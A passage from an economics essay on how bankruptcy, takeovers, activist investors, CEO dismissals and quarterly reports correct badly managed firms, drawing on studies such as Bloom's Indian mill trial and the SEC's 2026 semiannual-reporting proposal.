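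*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) found that efficiency and strong demand each helped producers survive in industries with separate data on prices and quantities. Loyal customers can therefore keep a wasteful firm in business longer than a more efficient competitor, and its owners will not learn from its profits that it is wasteful. The study also found that efficient producers tended to charge less, so measures based on revenue understated their efficiency.

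### A trial in Indian weaving mills

Some badly managed firms may have judged correctly that better management would not be worth the money and effort. To find out, Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues ran a randomised trial with Indian textile firms, which they reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013).

The trial began in 2008 with 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. They then stayed for four more months at randomly chosen plants to help managers introduce practices such as recording defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking yarn in the storeroom. The other plants got only the diagnosis and visits to collect data. Productivity at the plants with full consulting rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants than the owners in the comparison group. According to Scur and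 colleagues, an improvement of one standard deviation in management raised productivity by about 10%, close to estimates from non-experimental surveys.

The owners had not acted before mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices. Others had heard of them but doubted that they would pay, and saw nothing to fix because their firms were profitable and their cloth was no worse than their neighbours'. Correction had stalled at the first step because, although the mills had profits, rivals and customers, their accounts did not show how much money they were losing by not using the practices.

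Competition had not forced the worse mills to improve or close because the better ones could not grow enough to threaten them. Owners feared theft and trusted only relatives to run a plant, so the number of grown sons limited how many plants a family could manage. Tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and new firms had trouble raising money. To survive, a mill needed to do only as well as its actual rivals, as Alchian would have predicted.

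When the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants were still well ahead of the others in management practices, though they had dropped about half of those they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. The practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but very few had spread to other firms.

Losing half of the practices in about eight or nine years is a slippage of roughly 8% a year. In the previous section's model of inheritance, a better type of firm that grew 5% a year faster than its rivals still disappeared if slippage reached 5%. Copying between rivals could have rescued it, but hardly any was seen in Mumbai. The sample is tiny, though, and practices brought in by outsiders may fade faster than those a firm works out for itself.

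### How harmful practices outlast competition

The Indian owners were shielded from strong competition. But a harmful practice can last even in a fierce market if it spreads to new firms faster than existing firms fail because of it or abandon it. In *A Basic Theory of Inheritance* (2018), the management scholar Freek Vermeulen compares such practices to viruses, which can spread if they harm their hosts slowly enough to infect others first.

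The arithmetic is the same as for slippage in the previous section, except that copying replaces faster growth. If the practice spreads by copying at a rate of 10% a year, and 4% of the firms that have it fail or give it up each year, 60% of firms end up with it, even though all of them would be better off without it.

Firms copy harmful practices when the benefit comes well before the harm. Cutting research raises this year's profit but leaves a firm with few new products five or ten years later. By then, other firms will have seen the profit and made the same cut, and a firm with poor products may blame its designers rather than the lack of research.

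A bad practice may not visibly hurt any firm if all its competitors share it. Vermeulen gives the example of British newspapers, which adopted enormous pages after the government began taxing them by the page in 1712. The tax ended in 1855, but serious papers kept the format for about another century and a half, partly because they believed readers would not respect a smaller one. When *The Independent* brought out a smaller edition in 2003, its sales rose, and *The Times* soon followed. British newspapers had competed hard throughout, but page size put no publisher at a disadvantage because its rivals were making the same mistake.

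### From losses to bankruptcy

Bankruptcy usually comes late, because a run of losses ends a firm only when it has no cash left and cannot get more. For example, a firm that loses £20 million a year but has £60 million in the bank and £100 million of property it can sell or borrow against can continue for eight years without improving.

The American retailer Sears did much the same on a larger scale. Its last profitable year was 2010. It then sold or spun off one asset after another, including 235 shops for $2.7 billion in 2015 and the Craftsman tool brand for about $900 million in 2017, and borrowed from the hedge fund of its chairman, Edward Lampert. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2018. Four months later the fund bought the remaining shops, so the business stayed with the same owner.

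The next stage is default. A firm defaults when it misses a payment. It can also default earlier by breaking a covenant, a condition in a loan contract such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. Covenants are the nearest thing creditors have to an early warning, but a breach does not oblige them to act. They can waive it for a fee, give the firm more time, exchange some of the debt for shares, or demand repayment.

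The creditors' choice depends on whether the firm is worth more as a running business than broken up and sold. It also depends on whether they trust one another, because a lender who gives the firm more time risks another lender seizing the best assets. In a 1990 paper, Stuart Gilson, Kose John and Larry Lang studied 169 American companies in financial distress. About half reached a private deal with their creditors, which took 15 months on average. The others went through bankruptcy court, which took about 20 months.

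A firm that enters bankruptcy in the United States has two main routes. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, a trustee closes the firm, sells what it owns and pays the creditors in order of priority, with the shareholders last. Under Chapter 11, the firm keeps operating, usually under the same managers, while the court stops creditors from collecting their debts. For the first 120 days only the firm may propose a reorganisation plan, and a judge can extend that period to 18 months. Creditors vote on the plan in classes, and a class accepts it if those in favour hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted and make up more than half of the voters. The judge must also find that the reorganised firm is unlikely to fail again soon and that every creditor who objects will get at least as much as in a liquidation.

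The court stage of bankruptcy is now often short. Large firms commonly agree on terms with their main lenders before they file, and some leave court within weeks. But the decline before filing can last decades. General Motors sold about half of all new cars in America in the early 1960s and about a fifth by 2009. It lost some $80 billion between 2005 and 2008. It filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009 and sold its main business 40 days later to a new company largely owned by the US government.

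Bankruptcy tests whether a firm can pay its debts, not whether it is well run. If two equally well-run firms each earn £50 million a year before interest, and one owes its lenders £60 million a year while the other has no debt, only the first will fail. A poorly run firm without debt can decline for decades without going bankrupt. Reorganisation does not always fix a firm's problems either. The airline TWA filed for bankruptcy in 1992, 1995 and 2001.

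### Why lenders and governments keep failing firms alive

Some firms go years without earning enough to pay their interest. They should be close to going out of business, but many carry on because someone keeps supplying money. Economists call these zombie firms.

Banks sometimes keep failing firms alive to hide their own losses. Suppose a bank has lent a firm £100 million and would recover £40 million by closing it today. The bank could instead lend another £10 million so that the firm can keep paying interest. The firm then has a 20% chance of recovering and repaying everything, and an 80% chance of failing later with only £25 million left for the bank. On average the bank would get back £42 million, or £32 million after subtracting the new loan, which is less than it would recover by closing the firm today. But if the bank has only £50 million of capital, admitting a £60 million loss today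 would wipe out its shareholders. They will want the bank to lend because that gives them a 20% chance of avoiding this.

This happened on a large scale in Japan after property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap identified zombies as firms that paid less interest than even the safest borrowers should have paid. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), they found that more than a quarter of listed firms met this test in the later 1990s, compared with 5% to 15% before 1993. In industries with many zombies, healthy firms invested less and hired fewer people, because the zombies held on to customers and workers. Competition in such industries partly favours worse firms, since better ones may stay small or never start.

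Governments may rescue a firm to win votes, since the workers whose jobs are at risk know they would benefit, while the taxpayers who fund the rescue hardly notice the cost. They may also step in because the failure of a very large firm can bring down healthy suppliers and banks, which can make a rescue sensible even if the firm deserved to fail. The US government put about $50 billion into General Motors and lost about $11 billion of it. In 2020 many governments supported nearly all firms at once by guaranteeing loans, paying wages and, in some countries, suspending the duty to file for insolvency. Business failures fell during a deep recession.

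The number of zombies depends on the definition. In *Corporate Zombies* (2020), Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements count a listed firm as a zombie if its profits do not cover its interest for two years and investors value it poorly compared with others in its industry. They report that the share of zombies in 14 rich countries rose from about 4% in the mid-1980s to 15% in 2017. The Associated Press counted listed firms that had gone three years without enough profit to pay interest, and found nearly 7,000 worldwide in 2024, about 2,000 of them American. This kind of test can include young drug companies that have no product yet and whose investors expect losses.

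Banerjee and Hofmann found that about 25% of zombie firms eventually left the market, while 60% recovered enough to lose the label. The recovered firms remained weaker than those that had never been zombies, and many relapsed. So lenders are sometimes right to keep a struggling firm going, but the sceptics' argument requires such firms to leave the market quickly, and most of these did not.

### Who closes, and how soon

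Markets eliminate new businesses much more often than established ones. About a fifth of new American business establishments close within a year, about half within five years and around two-thirds within ten. By contrast, only eight of the 709 established firms that Bloom and Van Reenen tracked for a year after their interviews went bankrupt, or 1.1%. Their sample had about 50 very badly managed firms, so even if all eight bankruptcies came from that group, more than four in five of the worst firms survived the year.

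Better management helps a firm survive. Bloom and colleagues used Census data to follow about 32,000 plants from 2010 to 2015, and 11.8% of them closed. Plants with management scores one standard deviation higher were 3.1 percentage points less likely to close. This link was twice as strong for plants up to five years old as for those over twenty, which fits the idea that markets remove badly run firms mostly while they are young.

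These figures give a rough estimate of how long badly run plants last, assuming that the link between management scores and closure is linear and that a plant's risk of closing stays the same from year to year. A plant two standard deviations below the average score then has an 18% chance of closing within five years, compared with 11.8% for an average plant and 5.6% for one two standard deviations above. At those rates, half of the badly run plants would close within about 17 years, half of the average ones within 28 and half of the best within 60. Allowing for errors in the scores would cut the 17 years to about 15. Badly run plants clearly close sooner than well-run ones, but many survive for decades. Some will also have improved before they closed, and this calculation doesn't count that as a correction.

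Firms correct their own plants more firmly than markets correct firms. When Bloom and colleagues compared plants within the same firm, the link between a low management score and closure was more than 50% stronger than across plants generally. Head office can see each plant's figures and move work elsewhere, while a badly run firm with a single plant keeps operating until its money runs out. Yet about 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm, so head offices evidently tolerate large differences in how their plants are run.

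Well-managed firms also grow faster. In the Census data, plants that scored one standard deviation higher on management grew their employment by 7% more over five years, or about 1.4% a year. In the four-country survey, sales grew about 1.8% a year faster at a firm at the upper quartile for management than at one at the lower quartile. With these growth gaps, the formula in the previous section implies that better-managed firms would take 240 to 310 years to go from 10% of an industry to 90%. The time falls to a little over a century if we compare plants two standard deviations apart and allow for errors in the scores.

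Competition seems to speed up the correction of badly run firms. Scur and colleagues found that better-managed firms were larger in all 14 countries, but the link was much stronger in Denmark and the United States than in Russia and Pakistan, where corruption, red tape or protected markets may stop good firms from taking business from bad ones. These are correlations, and successful firms may also find it easier to afford good management. Firms can sometimes learn better management faster than good firms can grow and bad ones close. When a large new plant, usually owned by a multinational, opened in an American county, management at existing plants improved compared with counties that had narrowly lost the same investment. This happened only where managers often moved between the new plant's industry and the existing plant's, so managers who changed jobs seem to have brought good practices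 with them.

The very large firms that matter most in the argument about AI advice rarely fail outright. In the long-run records of the rating agency S&P, about 4% of companies with a speculative credit rating default in an average year, compared with about 0.1% of those with an investment-grade rating. Large firms do disappear, though. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies in *The Mortality of Companies* (2015) and found that about half of any group disappeared within roughly ten years, whatever their age. Most had merged with or been bought by other companies rather than gone bankrupt.

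## Takeovers, activist shareholders and the dismissal of chief executives

Creditors have little power over a badly run firm with few debts, but its shareholders can act while it is still profitable. They can sell it to someone who will run it better, elect new directors, or press the board to dismiss the chief executive. If shareholders acted promptly, weak but solvent firms would not last for decades.

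### Manne's market for corporate control

Henry Manne, an American law professor, set out the theory of disciplinary takeovers in 1965. At the time, most economists and lawyers judged a merger by whether it would reduce competition. Manne argued that buyers often want a company because they can run it better than its present managers, as McChesney recounts in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (1999). Poor management lowers profits, and the share price falls. An outsider who thinks the company could do better buys enough shares to control it, replaces the managers and gains when the price recovers.

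Manne called this the market for corporate control. He thought it protected small shareholders, who have too few votes to remove anyone themselves. His theory depends on the premise of a "high positive correlation" between how efficiently managers run a company and its share price.

*Maximum Maximization*, a post on Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, describes a hypothetical monopoly, which has no rivals to punish its waste. The company earns $50 million a year but could earn $100 million. At an interest rate of 5%, it is worth $1 billion now and would be worth $2 billion if well run. Whoever notices this first can buy 50.1% of the shares for $501 million, replace the chief executive and own shares worth about twice as much.

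### The free-rider problem

Caplan's raider buys at today's price, but shareholders who know the raider's plan have little reason to sell at that price. Suppose thousands of small shareholders own a company whose shares are worth $100 each now and would be worth $200 under new managers. The raider offers $130. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed does better to refuse, because her shares will soon be worth $200. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sells for less than $200, and at $200 the raider gains nothing on the shares and loses the cost of the bid.

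Shareholders who keep their shares in a takeover ride free on improvements that the raider pays for. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, concluded from this that a company with scattered shareholders can neglect their interests without becoming vulnerable to a bid.

A raider can still profit from shares bought before anyone knew of the plan. In an example from *Activism and Takeovers* (Burkart and Lee, 2019), an investor owns 10% of a company that is worth nothing under its present managers. She could raise its value to 100 at a cost to herself of 8. She has to pay full value for any shares she buys in the bid, so she gains only on her original 10%, and her profit is 10 − 8 = 2. With a 5% stake she would lose 3 and would not bid, even though the improvement would be worth far more to shareholders as a group than it cost.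 American investors must disclose a stake of more than 5%, and the share price usually jumps when they do, which makes a larger stake expensive to build.

Grossman and Hart suggested that a company's charter could reduce the problem by letting a successful raider withhold part of the gain from shareholders who refused to sell. The argument also assumes that no shareholder thinks her own decision matters. An owner whose block is large enough to decide whether the bid succeeds cannot rely on others to sell.

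### Premiums and misleading prices

Past takeovers fit the theory fairly well. Lecture notes by Maloney (2004) list studies of takeovers between 1963 and 1999 in which the target's shareholders gained 20% to 32% around the time of the bid, while the bidder's shareholders gained or lost about 1%. Free-riding could explain why sellers get nearly all the gain, but so could competition between bidders.

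Takeover premiums protect mediocre managers. If a bidder has to pay 25% above the market price, the bid is profitable only if the company would be worth over 25% more to its new owner than it is now. Managers can therefore waste up to a fifth of the company's potential value (25/125) before a bid becomes profitable, and slightly more when the bidder's banking and legal fees are included.

A company's share price can also stop reflecting how badly it is run. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a study by Alex Edmans, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang of 6,555 deals from 1980 to 2007. When investors expect a bid for a badly managed company, they buy its shares and push up the price. That leaves less profit for the bidder, who may then decide not to bid.

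### Poison pills, extra votes and size

Managers can also defend themselves against takeovers. A poison pill lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level. If a bidder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and the other holders each buy one new share for every share they own, the bidder's stake falls to 20 out of 180, or 11%. A staggered board usually puts only a third of the directors up for election each year, so even a bidder with a majority of the votes has to win at two annual meetings to control the board.

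*Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2022) reports that over 99% of large, established American companies have at least one of six common takeover defences. This figure overstates their protection, because one of the six, a generous payoff for executives who lose their jobs in a takeover, seems to make takeovers more likely. Counting only the companies with a poison pill in force understates it, because nearly any American board can adopt one overnight without asking shareholders. In Britain and Australia the law forbids poison pills, and shareholders can remove directors at any time.

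Defences usually delay a takeover or raise its price rather than prevent it. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill against Elon Musk in April 2022 and agreed to sell him the company ten days later. Defences can also benefit shareholders by helping the board bargain or protecting projects that take years to pay off. Karpoff and Wittry think the benefits are greatest in young companies and describe a study in which defences began to reduce a company's value four or five years after it listed. These companies removed a defence in only 1.3% of the years observed, so many kept them after they had become harmful.

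Shares with extra votes are much harder to overcome. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9% of the shares to control half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares. No bid for such a company can succeed unless the founder agrees, however low the share price falls.

Very large companies are simply too expensive to take over. Several American technology companies have passed $3 trillion in market value. A bidder who offered 25% above the market price for a company worth $3 trillion would need $3.75 trillion. All the world's mergers and acquisitions together came to a little over $5 trillion in the busiest years on record.

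### Do takeovers discipline managers?

Hostile takeovers, which go ahead after the target's managers have resisted, are rare. In *Do Takeover Laws Matter?*, Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2014) followed American listed companies from 1965 to 2013, excluding finance and a few regulated industries. A company's chance of a hostile takeover in a given year peaked at 0.52% in 1973 and reached 0.23% in 1987. From 1995 it was never more than about 0.1%, or roughly 1% over ten years. Even if badly run companies faced ten times that risk, hostile takeovers would take 69 years to reach half of them.

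These figures leave out managers who improved, or agreed to a friendly sale, because they feared a raid. A threat that owners seldom carry out can still change how managers behave, so researchers have to measure that effect directly.

Mitchell and Lehn (1990) studied bad acquisitions, one kind of visible error, in *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?* According to the investment firm AQR, their sample covered 1,158 companies and acquisitions made between 1982 and 1986. Acquisitions lowered the share prices of companies that later became takeover targets and raised those of companies that did not. Companies often later sold off the worst acquisitions, either after a takeover or to prevent one.

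In these cases investors detected the error almost at once, since the share price fell when the company announced the deal. The sanction followed at most about six and a half years later, because the study ended in July 1988. This is the best evidence for Manne's theory, but it comes from a decade when hostile takeovers were at least twice as common as they have been since 1995. A comparison of averages also does not show how many bad acquirers escaped.

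Researchers can also study how managers behave when takeovers become less likely. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that stopped a raider from merging with a target or selling its assets for three to five years unless the target's board had approved. Raiders often sold assets to repay the loans for their bids, so the laws made hostile bids harder to finance.

These laws apply where a company is legally registered, which is often not where its factories are. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company registered in a state with a new law and the other by a company registered in a state without one. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the first had newly protected managers.

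In the protected companies, wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, while productivity and the return on capital fell. The companies did not grow, which suggests that managers were not trying to run bigger companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan inferred that managers prefer a quiet life, without closures or quarrels over pay.

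Later work has cast doubt on these results. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that a law's effect depends on the other laws, court rulings and company defences already in place. Baker (2022), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, reran the standard tests with newer statistical methods and found little reliable evidence that the laws changed what companies did, possibly because boards could already block raiders with a poison pill. If so, studying the laws cannot show how managers would behave under a serious threat of takeover, and the quiet-life result is weaker evidence than it once seemed.

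### The trade in factories

Most takeovers are friendly, and a friendly sale can still improve a badly run factory. *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Sadun, Schuh and colleagues, 2025) matched the Census Bureau's management scores for American plants to ownership records. Well-managed firms bought and opened more plants than badly managed ones did. When a plant changed owners, its score rose by about 0.31 points for every point by which the new owner's score exceeded the old owner's.

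Sadun and colleagues estimated the value of this trade in plants by fitting a model of the economy to the data. In the model, each firm has a level of head-office ability that all its plants share, and owners can spend money to improve each plant's practices. Each plant put up for sale goes to the firm that stands to gain most from it. Average output in the model was 4.15 when firms could trade plants and 3.62 without mergers and acquisitions.

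They describe this as a loss of about 15% of GDP, with a similar loss of management quality. The fall from 4.15 to 3.62 is about 13%, while 15% is the gain from allowing mergers. In another simulation, they weakened competition by making customers less sensitive to price. Output fell by 10% because badly run plants closed more slowly and well-run firms grew less.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions in *Management and Firm Dynamism*. In the model, owners sell plants by choice, so it does not test whether raiders can remove managers who want to stay. Head-office ability changes only by chance, so a board cannot raise it by hiring a better chief executive. If boards could, a change of owner would look less valuable. The model also fixes how strongly customers react to prices, which rules out the usual objection to mergers, that they create monopolies that charge more. Because the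 model compares two economies that have each had time to settle, it gives the size of the benefit but not how many years it takes to arrive.

### Activist funds

An activist fund buys a minority stake, usually a few per cent, and campaigns for change. It may ask for a seat on the board, a new chief executive, the sale of a division or the sale of the whole company. If the board refuses, the fund can nominate its own candidates for the board and ask other shareholders to vote for them.

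Activist campaigns are now much more common than hostile takeovers. Burkart and Lee cite a count of 1,492 campaigns from 2000 to 2007, or nearly 190 a year. At a hostile takeover rate of 0.1%, the roughly 4,000 companies that Cain and colleagues followed in a typical year would have had about four takeovers. Barclays counted 243 activist campaigns worldwide in 2024.

Activist campaigns between 2000 and 2007 cost $10.5 million on average, about a third of what the activist gained on its shares before costs. In a separate sample of 611 campaigns with specific demands, 52% succeeded at least in part. A company's size is less of an obstacle to an activist than to a bidder, because an activist needs votes but does not have to buy most of them. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the company's board with the backing of some of the world's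 largest investment companies. If a founder holds most of the votes, though, an activist can only try to persuade the founder.

Activists have a free-rider problem too, because other shareholders benefit from any improvement without paying for the campaign. This can lead activists to choose smaller improvements. In another of Burkart and Lee's examples, an investor with a 10% stake can raise a company's value from 0 to 100 at a cost of 7, or to 200 at a cost of 20. As an activist, she makes 10 − 7 = 3 from the smaller improvement and 20 − 20 = 0 from the larger, so she chooses the smaller. A bidder who had bought a majority would choose the larger, but shareholders would foresee this and demand the full 200 for their shares. The bidder would then make no profit, so the more valuable improvement may never happen.

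There is some evidence that activists improve how companies work as well as their share prices. In *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Brav, Jiang and Kim (2011) used Census data on individual plants and found that production became more efficient in the three years after a typical campaign. However, some activists may pick companies that were about to recover anyway.

### How boards dismiss chief executives

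Boards can dismiss a chief executive without a bidder or an activist, but they seldom do so openly. Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) reports that large American companies dismissed about 2% of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. In Taylor's model, the board gradually learns how able the chief executive is and weighs the benefit of a replacement against its cost. The model matched the low dismissal rate only if boards behaved as if each dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of this apparent cost to directors' own reluctance and estimated that shareholders' wealth would be 3% higher without that reluctance.

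The 2% figure includes only departures that researchers classify as forced. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so many researchers use a rule that Robert Parrino published in 1997. It classifies a departure as forced if the press reports that it was, or if the chief executive is under 60 and either leaves without a reason such as illness or another job or retires with less than six months' notice. The rule can miss a 62-year-old whom the board has quietly persuaded to retire.

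In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well, instead of classifying departures as forced or voluntary. If, hypothetically, 6% of chief executives at thriving companies left each year and 14% at struggling ones, poor performance would account for eight of those 14 percentage points. Jenter and Lewellen attributed between 38% and 55% of all departures to poor performance. If about one chief executive in ten leaves each year, poor performance leads to the departure of around 4% or 5% of chief executives a year, at least twice Taylor's rate.

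Some of these people may have chosen to leave a struggling company, but the company gets a new chief executive either way, so I think the higher figure is the better guide to how often poor results lead to a change at the top. The recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 2,221 departures of American chief executives in 2024, the most since it began counting in 2002. This newer count does not settle the question, because it includes private firms and charities and does not show how many of the executives who left had performed badly.

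Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards learn slowly about a chief executive's ability. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a weak chief executive lowers a company's return on assets by two percentage points a year, while luck typically moves it up or down by five. Averaging over n years shrinks the effect of luck to 5/√n points, so it takes 25 years for the two-point loss to be twice the effect of luck. Almost no one stays in the job that long. The accounts alone will therefore seldom show whether a chief executive is weak, but directors can judge sooner by also looking at budgets, staff departures and failed projects.

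Boards also misjudge how much of a company's performance is due to its chief executive. In a 2015 study of American companies, Jenter and Fadi Kanaan found that chief executives were twice as likely to be forced out when their industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th. Since no single chief executive causes an industry slump, some boards evidently dismiss people for bad luck, and others who deserve to go may keep their jobs during a boom.

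Dismissing a chief executive often helps. Mark Huson, Paul Malatesta and Robert Parrino reported in 2004 that companies' operating results, compared with those of similar companies, tended to worsen before a change of chief executive and improve afterwards. But a new chief executive who keeps the same strategy and advisers may repeat the old mistakes.

### Errors that leave a gap in the price

Bidders and activists look for companies that would be worth more in other hands. If P is a company's market value, V its value to a new owner, b the premium as a fraction of P, and c the cost of the bid, a bidder with no shares to begin with gains only if

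V > P(1 + b) + c.

The mistakes most likely to pass this test are large, visible and easy to undo, such as a bad acquisition that a new owner can sell or a division that loses money every year. If investors have not noticed a mistake, P may be too high for a bid to be profitable. A mistake that everyone in the industry shares does not raise V above P, because the new owner would make it too. British newspaper publishers who all believed in large pages would have seen no reason to buy one another to change the page size.

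The formula includes harm to outsiders only if it costs the company money, and a takeover can make that harm worse. Suppose a chemical company treats waste that it could legally dump. It is worth $900 million, but would be worth $1.2 billion if it dumped the waste instead. A bidder who pays a 25% premium, or $1.125 billion in total, and then dumps the waste makes $75 million before costs.

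## Quarterly reports as a source of feedback

Outside shareholders rarely demand a new chief executive or a sale of the company until they learn something is going wrong. In the United States, their main regular source of figures is the quarterly report, which is also the closest thing in business to the continuous feedback Sowell described.

### What a quarterly report contains

Most American public companies file three quarterly reports a year, on a form called the 10-Q, and cover the fourth quarter in their annual report. Each 10-Q is due 40 days after the quarter ends, or 45 for smaller companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, describes the contents in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to change the system. A 10-Q includes full financial statements, the managers' own discussion of the results, and any lawsuits, new risks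 and missed debt payments. The chief executive and finance chief must certify it.

An outside accountant reviews the financial statements in a quarterly report but does not audit them. An auditor tests the company's records and gives an opinion on whether the statements present its finances fairly. A reviewer mostly questions managers and compares figures, and reports only whether they found anything that needs changing. The SEC infers from a Canadian study that one quarterly review costs about 6% as much as the annual audit.

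The 10-Q mainly helps with detection, one of the four steps of correction. It can show that profit margins fell, but its figures combine the results of thousands of decisions and seldom show which one caused the drop. The only explanation in the report comes from the managers, who may have made the mistake themselves.

### A mistake that raises profit first

Mistakes can also take many quarters to detect, because some improve results before damaging them. Suppose a software company has 12,000 customers on three-year contracts, each paying $10,000 a quarter, and 1,000 contracts come up for renewal every quarter. The company cuts customer support, which saves $9 million a quarter. Unhappy customers can't leave until their contracts end, but each quarter 150 more customers than before decline to renew. Each quarter's additional departures reduce quarterly revenue by another $1.5 million.

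Profit is $7.5 million above its old level in the first quarter after the cut and $6 million above it in the second. It stays above the old level through the fifth quarter, matches it in the sixth and drops below it in the seventh, 21 months after the decision, when 1,050 extra customers have left. Revenue falls by a little over 1% a quarter from the start, so a careful analyst might suspect trouble sooner. But a new rival or a weak economy could cause the same fall, and the managers can point to higher profits.

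### What changed when companies reported more often

The United States has several times changed how often companies must report. The SEC made many companies report their sales every quarter from 1946 but dropped the rule in 1953. In 1955 it introduced a half-yearly report with little more than an income statement, which it replaced in 1970 with the quarterly 10-Q.

In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. They found that investment fell substantially when reports became more frequent. This could be beneficial if shareholders who saw results sooner were stopping wasteful projects. In a theoretical model, Frank Gigler and colleagues (2014) showed that frequent reports can both deter projects that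 lose money and tempt managers to prefer quick results. Kraft and his co-authors judged that short-sighted management best explained their findings.

Studies of the same period also found benefits. Renhui Fu and colleagues (2012) reported that companies with more frequent reports had a smaller gap between well-informed and poorly informed traders, and that investors accepted a lower return for holding their shares. Marty Butler and colleagues (2007) found that share prices reflected earnings sooner at companies that chose to report more often, but found no significant improvement at those that the 1970 rule forced to do so. Companies that choose frequent reporting may be the ones that gain most from it, so their results are a poor guide to the effects of requiring it for all companies.

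Britain provides a more recent but weak test. From 2007 it required listed companies to publish statements between their half-yearly reports. These had to describe important events and the company's general position, but many gave no sales or earnings figures. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal (2017) found that the rule had no statistically significant effect on investment, although more analysts followed the companies. Britain dropped the requirement in 2014, and by the end of 2015 fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports. Those that stopped lost some analyst coverage. Because so few stopped, the repeal provides little evidence about the effects of ending quarterly reports.

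Results from other countries conflict. Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that European companies required to report quarterly made more use of tricks such as overproduction, which raises reported profit by assigning some fixed costs to unsold goods. In Singapore, Peter Kajüter and colleagues (2019) found that compulsory quarterly reports reduced the value of smaller companies but found no sign of short-sighted investment. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2018) offer the most direct evidence on correction. Their results suggest that frequent reports help shareholders stop managers from misusing company money.

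### Managing to the target

Managers know that investors will compare each quarter's earnings with a forecast, and some run the company to match it. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). They found that 78% would give up at least a little long-term value to keep earnings smooth. To meet an earnings target, about 80% would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. These are only stated intentions, and the sacrifices were mostly small, but the executives were admitting to behaviour that harms their own shareholders.

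It can be easy for a company to meet an earnings target by postponing spending. If a company with 100 million shares is heading for earnings of 98 cents a share and analysts expect a dollar, it can close the gap by postponing $2 million of maintenance (ignoring tax). Investors then see that the company met the forecast. The company has to pay for the maintenance in a later quarter, which makes that quarter's target harder to meet and gives managers a reason to postpone something else.

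The same report can therefore inform investors and distort the managers' decisions they are trying to judge. Less frequent reports might reduce the distortion, but managers would still have a target every six months. The SEC doubts that the switch would do much for investments that take five or ten years to pay off, and thinks executive pay and companies' own earnings forecasts may matter more. In a survey by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 85% of respondents said incentives and pay were significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in the reporting interval.

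### The SEC's 2026 proposal

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report (file S7-2026-15). President Trump had called for such a switch in a social media post the previous September (White & Case, *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*, 2026). The new Form 10-S would cover six months, with the same kinds of contents and the same deadlines as the 10-Q. Like the 10-Q, it would be reviewed by an accountant but not audited. Companies would choose once a year by ticking a box on the annual report.

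The SEC estimates that a company that switched to half-yearly reports would save $198,000 a year in direct costs. A review of the SEC's analysis by MFA (2026), a trade association for hedge funds and other investment managers, says the SEC puts the proposal's total benefits at about $394 million a year and its costs at $159 million. Those totals match what about 1,200 companies would save on quarterly reports and spend on half-yearly ones, so they leave out any harm to investors. The SEC also hopes that managers would have more time to run the business and that more companies would go public, though it cites a study that attributes only about 7% of the fall in the likelihood of going public since 2000 to regulatory costs. It argues that investors have better sources of information between reports than they had before 1970. Companies must now disclose certain major events, such as missed debt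 payments, within four business days, and may not give important news to favoured investors first.

Opponents reply that these other sources leave large gaps. The Shadow SEC (2026), a group of academics who comment on securities regulation, points out that American companies have no general duty to announce important news promptly. The software company above could lose 150 extra customers a quarter without any one departure requiring an announcement. In its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors calls the quarterly report a "reality check" on share prices and expects more volatile prices without it. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), an independent research group, reviewed the evidence and found the benefits unclear.

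By 8 August, the public had sent more than 170,000 original letters about the plan, and 99.5% of them opposed it, according to Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who tracked the comments (MLex, *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*). People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, however, and in a 2019 survey by the stock exchange Nasdaq, 75% of 183 listed companies thought that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reports.

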